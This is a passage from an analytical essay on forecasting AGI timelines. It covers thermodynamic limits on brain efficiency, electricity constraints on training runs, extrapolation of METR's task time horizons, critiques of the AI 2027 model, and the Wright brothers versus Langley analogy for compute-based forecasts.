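20 / (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

A brain that obeys this limit can't erase more bits than that on 20 watts.

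Carlsmith, whose limit method rests on this calculation, asked the physicist David Wolpert about it. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert accepted it as a first rough upper bound but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula describes a simple memory at one temperature, but a brain keeps taking in new information and does many computations at once. Wolpert also expected the true number of erasures to be much lower than the bound, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length.

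### How close the brain comes to the limit

Yudkowsky says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its temperature. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which he says may be close to 100 per cent efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution.

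Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and computer hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a device of its size. He adds several costs to Landauer's minimum:

- A switch that works at the bare minimum is too unreliable to use, and a reliable one needs roughly fifty times as much energy.
- Signals lose energy along every nanometre of wire, so the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt.
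- A synapse in effect multiplies numbers, and doing this to a precision of 8 bits takes about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

The total is 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 or so that he thinks the brain uses.

Cannell thinks the brain's distance from the practical limit of energy efficiency matters for timelines. If the brain is a million times less efficient than that limit, hardware could keep improving for about two decades after computers match the brain. If the brain is close to the limit, matching it will use up most of the improvement left in conventional chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he used the second case to argue against a scenario in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more efficient than a brain.

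Yudkowsky, quoted by the commenter spxtr, asked how this could be right when about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, which then has to take them back up, and each of those steps is irreversible. Cannell explains that a synapse needs many particles to represent a value precisely, much as a poll needs many respondents. But physics doesn't require multiplication to work that way. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) calculates that the minimum energy for digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers is about 19,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. It also disputes his other energy estimates. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable, and moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

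Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which recover none of that energy, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Wolpert doubts that engineers can get below Landauer's limit by making a computer's operations reversible, because the computer has to erase its stored records before anyone can reuse it. His objection doesn't support Cannell's higher limit, because the critics' argument doesn't require computers to get below Landauer's limit.

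Cannell helped fund a prize for people who checked his work. One winner calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of coaxial cable and got about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum for a wire. This shows that his minimum isn't a law of physics, though a thick cable is a poor guide to what fits inside a chip or a skull. The prize's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reports becoming much more sceptical of them in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

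The critics' calculations support the claim Yudkowsky actually made, which was about the thermodynamic limit. Cannell may still be roughly right about what engineers can build soon with familiar components.

The exact figure of half a million deserves little weight, however, because estimates of the brain's efficiency differ widely. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) puts the brain almost at Landauer's limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements of blowfly vision that put neurons millions of times above it.

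| Estimate | What it counts | Energy used, as a multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky | The brain's computation, with ion pumping as the main waste | 500,000 |
| *Brain activity and cognition* | Visual information in blowflies | 17 million |
| *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* | Computation by neurons, compared with an ideal device | 100 million |
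| Sandberg | One bit erased per spike | About 10^11 |

Much of the disagreement is about how much computation the brain does. Ma and Guo say the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communication, and they compare this with a lower limit of 2.37 watts, which they call a rough reference. The limit is the power needed for 128 erasures per operation at their figure of 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, the limit falls to 0.0004 watts, and the brain uses about 8,000 times as much. A forecaster can't use the brain's efficiency to work out how much it computes, because calculating the efficiency requires already knowing that number.

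### Efficient hardware and efficient methods

Even a brain that ran exactly at Landauer's limit might be using a wasteful method. The energy needed for a task is the product of two things:

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task

Landauer's limit applies to the energy used per operation. A forecast of how much compute AGI requires depends instead on the number of operations, which varies with the algorithm.

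The brain can use less energy per operation than a computer and still use more energy on the whole task. Sandberg notes that sorting or adding up a thousand numbers takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 150-watt processor that finishes in ten microseconds uses 0.0015 joules, nearly 50 million times less. The brain may well use less energy on each basic operation, but it needs far more of them, because people do arithmetic with machinery that evolved for other purposes. For a task such as walking across a crowded room, the brain might use less energy than the computer.

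Yudkowsky's figure is about the first factor, but he uses it to support a claim about the second, that AGI could need fewer operations than a brain. He reasons that evolution has had far longer to improve neurons than general intelligence, so if neurons are still so wasteful, general intelligence probably is too. This is a reasonable guess about how evolution works, but it is only an analogy, and measuring the brain's energy use can't confirm it. Cannell leaves software out of *Brain Efficiency*. He believes the brain's software is also efficient, but calls his argument for this "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

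Readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also asked why efficiency should limit AI when developers can use more power. A data centre isn't restricted to the volume of a skull or the energy a body gets from food. One reader pointed out that birds may fly further than jets on the same energy, but jets are faster and carry passengers. According to another, Cannell accepted that energy wouldn't tightly constrain early AGI. If so, whether the brain is near the efficiency limit has little bearing on when AGI arrives, though it may affect how much AGI costs to run and how much better it can get.

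### Electricity as a limit on supply

Energy affects timelines in a more practical way, because developers can't run chips without electricity. For a training run,

training compute = power × operations per joule × duration

An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, if it draws its full 700 watts. At 700 watts each, Meta's 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 11 megawatts, and the 100,000 in xAI's Colossus about 70 megawatts. The table uses the same efficiency for three training runs. It includes only the chips' energy use and leaves out the additional energy needed for cooling and the rest of the servers.

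| Training run | FLOP | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, over 67 days | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 megawatts | 18 gigawatt-hours |
| A run the size of Grok 4's, over 100 days | 5 × 10^26 | 100 megawatts | 240 gigawatt-hours |
| A made-up future run, over 100 days | 10^30 | 200 gigawatts | 490,000 gigawatt-hours |

Llama's 18 gigawatt-hours would power about 3,500 brains for thirty years, but this comparison is no use for a forecast, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. Comparing the runs' power needs with the electricity supply is more useful. The United States had about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2022, according to Stiefel and Coggan. A run like Grok 4's needs less than a ten-thousandth of that capacity, while the hypothetical run would need a sixth.

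Sandberg wrote in 2016 that computing capacity had grown about as fast as energy efficiency, so the two trends cancelled out. Training compute now grows much faster than efficiency. If it rises fivefold a year while efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the power needed for the largest run rises 3.2-fold a year, assuming that runs stay the same length. Starting from 100 megawatts, a single run would need as much power as all US generating capacity in 2022 in about eight years. Well before then, either compute would have to grow more slowly or chips would have to improve faster.

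A shortage of power can therefore delay AI even if developers have enough money and chips. Suppose the largest developer can only double its power supply each year because power stations and grid connections take time to build. With the same improvement in chips, its training compute grows 3.1-fold a year instead of fivefold. The wait for the hypothetical training run of 10^30 FLOP rises from 4.7 years to 6.7.

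The two-year delay comes entirely from the supply side of the forecast. Figures for power stations and data centres are no help in deciding whether the compute requirement should be 10^27 or 10^33 FLOP. If researchers found a method that needed a tenth as much compute, the same run would take 20 gigawatts instead of 200.

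## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Cotra chose not to extrapolate from what AI had already achieved, because nobody agreed on what to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since proposed a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model by the length of task it can complete. That length is called the model's time horizon, and it has grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters who extend this trend don't need to estimate what a brain does or how much compute AI requires, because they are extrapolating an output of AI development instead of an input. They must still decide what length of task would show that AI has the ability in question.

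### Measuring a model in human working time

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. In a one-hour task, the worker writes a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the worker tries to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

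Professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 attempts at the tasks, which took them 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = s × (log h − log t)

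Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, while *h* and *s* are numbers fitted separately for each model. If *t* equals *h*, then *x* is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The number *s* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other success rate *p*, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives

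time horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. A ratio of five corresponds to an *s* of about 0.86. At that value, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours has an 88 per cent chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 23 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Length is also only part of what makes a task hard for a model, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three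 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its latest measurements

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Across the models in between, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together.

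*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, reached a similar conclusion after allowing for errors in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to its better workers remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

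In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) left the estimated doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged at 196.5 days, but lowered the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Other estimates also show faster recent growth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *METR time horizons* (2026), a forum post from February, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

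By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

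METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

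### Extending the trend to a month

A working month is 167 hours. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes

log(167 / 12) / log(2) = 3.8 doublings

If the task horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches one month in June 2027, 498 days after February 2026. If it doubles every 207 days, it reaches one month in April 2028, after 787 days. The starting point matters about as much as the rate. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, the faster trend reached one month by the end of July 2026. If it was 5.3 hours, the faster trend reaches one month in November 2027.

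The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the past growth easier. The same data provide very little evidence about the steps from 12 hours to 167, because the set has so few tasks that long.

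"Able to do a month of work" can also mean several things, and the table dates four of them.

| What has to reach one month | Starting horizon | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's tasks | 12 hours, February 2026 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% success on METR's tasks | 2.4 hours, February 2026 | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| 50% success on a month's work by someone who knows the code | 12 hours, February 2026, with a target ten times as long | August 2028 | February 2030 |
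| 80% success on research work inside OpenAI | 12 minutes, September 2026 | February 2030 | March 2032 |

The second row assumes that the 80 per cent horizon is still a fifth of the 50 per cent one. A reader of *METR time horizons* said that the two had begun to diverge, so the dates in that row may be too early.

The third row adjusts for familiarity with the work. METR's workers come to each task as a new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a month of a maintainer's work counts as 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, and the row uses ten.

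The last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. From models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, Naam estimated that the best model of September 2026 would have an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. The horizons he found for work at OpenAI and Google were 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours was not measured directly, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when given tasks from its own work.

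The dates in the table range from 2027 to 2032, although every row uses METR's growth rates and the same word, "month", for the horizon. The date therefore depends more on what the horizon stands for than on which doubling time is used. This is the same conversion step as before, here from the length of a test task to the ability to do a job.

Cotra thinks the dates could be earlier if long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since different people could do them in parallel. She suspects many projects lasting months or years are partly like this. Each line of code depends closely on the lines around it, but a team can divide an online shop into a checkout page and an inventory system. If she is right, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with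 some agents acting as managers. On the faster trend, the 50 per cent horizon reaches 80 hours in January 2027. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### What could produce the trend

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Newer models were also better at reasoning and using tools. These improvements don't explain why the horizon should double at a steady pace.

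One simple explanation is that every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Halving the risk would then double the horizon, and an exponential trend would only require developers to keep halving it. This explanation implies that 80 per cent horizons are 3.1 times shorter than 50 per cent ones, but METR found a factor of four to six, so the risk per minute must differ considerably between tasks.

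*METR time horizons* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began with little of this training and could increase it very quickly. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring. The trend may therefore reflect the kind of work at which models are improving fastest. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this by rating their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features like a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them about as quickly as on the less messy ones. But even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison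 can't show how fast models improve at work that only a person can judge.

### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply an explicit mechanism. Let Y be the 50 per cent horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for research experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. They assume that

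- Y depends only on A × C, which is effective compute;
- A increases each year by an amount proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ reflects how much experiments help and β how much harder it gets to find new ideas.

If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, the one rate at which extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Assuming that C and E grow together,

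growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within this model γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

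Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Plots of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales were nearly straight lines with similar slopes, and a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation. The lines flattened slightly at the top, though less after a correction for how developers divided compute between model size and data. Most of the horizons were also inferred from other benchmarks, so Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

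They estimate γ at 0.454, so each doubling of the horizon requires 4.6 times as much effective compute. Going from 12 hours to a month requires about 330 times as much. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander measured, effective compute would increase that much in about two and a half years.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a month-long horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the lines is real, a week-long horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

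The crucial assumption is that the formula for A includes compute for experiments but not researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. In an appendix they add human researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

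But the appendix formula gives a very different answer if AI can do researchers' work. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and its growth rate halves. With the same estimates, research labour growing nearly sevenfold a year would cancel the slowdown. No company can hire people that fast, but the useful work AI does could grow at that rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and says AI's own contribution probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

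Davidson, whose takeoff model let AI contribute to research, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't be as strict a limit as some economists believed. Compute could still become the limit later, especially if many of the best algorithms work only in large training runs. The assumption made by Whitfill and colleagues therefore looks wrong for Anthropic in 2026, though their model may still be a fair guide to what happens if compute does become the limit. OpenAI's projected slowdown is still two years away, so nobody can yet compare their dates with events.

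### AI 2027 and a curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting forecasts, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, extrapolated METR's 80 per cent horizon to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Jurkovic thought such an AI would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

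Each forecaster gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth and about the same to something faster. In the faster case, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the trend bent upwards on a logarithmic scale, as Kurzweil's price curve did. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the writer titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what this implies. The time needed for *n* doublings is

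4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever its initial value. The next table compares the two curves without the forecasters' later adjustments.

| Starting horizon and target | Doublings | Equal doublings of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
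| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 months | 44.6 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets differ by a factor of 80. If every doubling takes the same time, their dates are 28 months apart, but on the accelerating curve they are only eight months apart. The bottom row adapts an experiment by a Reddit user, who ran the forecasters' program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Since cutting AI's present ability 60-billion-fold hardly changes the forecast, its date can't depend much on METR's measurements.

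The date depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last. The original program fixed this reduction at 10 per cent, with no uncertainty, which puts Lifland's target 37 months away. With a reduction of 5 per cent, the target would be 51 months away, and with 15 per cent, 28 months.

The forecasters gave reasons for expecting acceleration. They thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes few new skills, while going from one day to two takes more. In reply, titotal argued that an amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job but a year-long one needs real experience, and that models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited companies releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was, so this was a reason to expect a slower trend, and Lifland agreed to remove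 it from the argument for acceleration.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but stood by the forecast. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found it more plausible than titotal's alternative. They thought the case for acceleration was strongest at very long horizons, since an AI that can do century-long tasks should have little trouble with longer ones. They also argued that a forecaster has to include important factors even when there are no data on them. Their revised model gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of their arrival by the end of 2027.

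The reply makes a reasonable case that growth could accelerate, but it doesn't justify this particular curve. The argument about skills gives no reason to choose 10 per cent, and that figure determines the forecast date.

The project's later AI Futures Model is more explicit about the source of acceleration, which is that AI speeds up progress by taking over more of the research. In August 2026 its most optimistic user, Kokotajlo, gave a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This means an AI that a company would rather keep, even if it had to fire all its human researchers, than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

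### The forecasts and events

In 2025 the forecast in *AI 2027* looked too fast. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon in August was 25 minutes. A reader in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the accelerating line on a graph from the project reached four hours by the end of that year. The formula with its central values gives one to two hours by then, but GPT-5 was also well short of that.

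The horizon then grew faster than most forecasters expected. At the 2025 study's rate, it would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to about five hours by February 2026, just below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40 hours. By March, she guessed it would be over 100 hours. Her January forecast was too low because she had mostly extended the older trend, and nobody could tell at the time whether the faster one would last.

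METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI's contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their own model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The median date is February 2027 in the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure, and simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

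February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler dates because it comes from the rare simulations in which the model happened to be right, and because Lifland and colleagues tried but failed to establish firmly what was wrong with the model. All their dates also depend heavily on an assessment whose best evidence is secret.

In the same month, Naam judged *AI 2027* to be far too optimistic, with horizons more than 100 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between companies, since Anthropic could be ahead and hasn't published comparable figures. But both judgements could be right even about one company. Researchers can work much faster by giving an AI hundreds of 12-minute jobs and checking the results, even though the AI can't reliably do a day's work on its own. In that case AI can speed up research long before its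 horizon on real work reaches a month, and a forecaster who waits for that horizon will date the speed-up too late.

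## When one resource does set the pace: early aeroplanes and deep learning

A forecast based on one resource can still give roughly the right date if everything else needed is ready by the time that resource arrives. The aeroplane is the best-known example. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo imagines someone in the late 1800s who expects flying machines soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do. A sceptic replies that birds flap and machines don't, that nobody knows how birds soar or steer without crashing, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. People flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle, even though the sceptic's facts were correct.

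Kokotajlo suspected that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable, checked the Wright brothers' engine, and then had a research assistant collect figures for other engines of the period. Many engines have no surviving figures, most of the steam-engine weights are for whole locomotives, and the line for birds comes from one species. He doubts that better data would change the conclusion. He also estimates that human muscle at its peak has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, which would explain why nobody had flown by flapping or pedalling.

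For AI, the corresponding milestone is enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Cotra started from the same quantity for her lifetime anchor, then multiplied it by a thousand.

### Why the brain would look difficult either way

Kokotajlo mainly wants to refute arguments that human-level AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give a machine. Even if a very simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough, evolution wouldn't have built one. It would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances. Evolution would instead have packed instincts and shortcuts into a small brain, which would be as complicated, efficient and hard to understand as the brains people have. So these properties are almost no evidence about how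 hard AI is to build.

A sceptic therefore has to show that transformative AI needs the property, and that researchers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough compute. Kokotajlo's example is learning from little data. An AI that runs a company can't practise on thousands of companies first. Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people, and larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it yet. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was far off because engines wasted energy or because nobody could control a flying machine. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and inventors solved control quickly enough.

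### The two machines of 1903

Two teams tried to fly a piloted, powered aeroplane in late 1903. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had the Aerodrome, whose engine his assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt from an earlier design. Wilbur and Orville Wright had the Flyer. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) gives the power and weight of the Aerodrome's engine, and *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (Hobbs, 1971) gives the figures for the Flyer's.

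| Engine | Horsepower | Weight | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerodrome, engine alone | 52.4 | 56 kg | 690 |
| Aerodrome, with flywheels, radiator, tanks and cooling water | 52.4 | 94 kg | 420 |
| Flyer | About 12 | 64 to 82 kg | 110 to 140 |

Langley's engine had a power-to-weight ratio three to six times better than the Wrights' engine. The range is wide because the recorded weights of the Wrights' engine only sometimes include accessories. According to Google Arts & Culture, no engine in the world had a better ratio than Langley's until 1906.

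The Aerodrome fell into the Potomac River on 7 October and again on 8 December. Nine days later the Flyer made four flights, the longest covering 260 metres in 59 seconds.

Accounts differ on why the Aerodrome failed. In Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, the curator Peter Jakab blames poor controls and a structure that Langley had scaled up from his models without allowing for how much faster the loads grow. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* says the craft caught on its launcher both times, and Manly also called the failures launching accidents. If the launcher was to blame, the crashes are weak evidence about the wings and controls. Glenn Curtiss, another aircraft builder, made short hops in the Aerodrome in 1914, but only after substantial changes to it. None of these accounts blames a shortage of engine power.

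The Wrights spent much less time on their engine. According to Hobbs, they considered control the basic problem of flight, and they worked on it from 1899 with a kite and then three gliders. Air & Space's *The Original* describes how they learned to control movement about all three axes and tested model wings in a wind tunnel in late 1901. They began work on the engine just before Christmas 1902, aiming for 8 horsepower, and had it running in February.

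They could manage with so little because the power an aeroplane needs depends on the rest of its design. In level flight,

power needed = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

The lift-to-drag ratio is the upward force on the aeroplane divided by the air resistance, and better wings raise it. The Wrights designed their propellers as rotating wings, which turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful thrust, according to *Wright Engines & Props*. With propellers half as efficient, the same aeroplane would need twice the power. The requirement falls as knowledge improves, which is Yudkowsky's point about AGI, and for aeroplanes engineers can write down the formula.

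### The decade, the year and the winner

The comparison supports the claim that flight required enough engine power, but not the use of engines to predict the year. In a lecture in September 1901, Wilbur Wright said that engine builders had already made working motors of 9 pounds per horsepower, or about 180 watts per kilogram. That was half the weight per horsepower he thought an aeroplane could accept, and better than the engine that flew two years later. Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for over half a mile in 1896. Yet although Wilbur knew that the engines were good enough, he later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

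Yudkowsky uses flight as a warning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says people foresaw flight, but some expected it decades too early and others said two years beforehand that it was fifty years away.

Kokotajlo makes a more limited claim, that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. The Wrights' later engines are some evidence for this. Those they built from 1908 to 1911 produced two to three times as much power for their weight as the 1903 engine. A rival whose wings and propellers needed twice as much power as the Flyer's could therefore have had a suitable engine about five years later.

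But that rival would still have needed a way to control the aircraft. Kokotajlo argues that extra power makes the whole design problem easier. He suggests that a crude U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip would fly if its engine were a hundred times as powerful for its weight. He adds that more power doesn't make up for a bad design, and that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground with any engine. Langley's three- to sixfold advantage wasn't enough to overcome the Aerodrome's other faults. At the rate the Wrights' engines improved between 1903 and 1908, a hundredfold gain would have taken more than twenty years. So if nobody had solved control by thought and experiment, more power might not have made flight possible until the late 1920s.

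Hindsight is also a problem. Kokotajlo chose his variable before seeing the graph, but he already knew that aeroplanes have engines and when they first flew. Someone choosing in 1880 could have picked material strength or wing area. Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions with obvious counterparts in nature. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence for short timelines.

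### Shulman's argument for watching compute

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the evolution of intelligence, gives compute priority for a different reason. He accepts that AI progress also depends on researchers, but compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than research labour, so it probably explains more of the progress. Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, which they do by running experiments.

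A simple model shows how the argument works. Measure growth in orders of magnitude, and suppose that

yearly progress = a × growth in compute + b × growth in research labour

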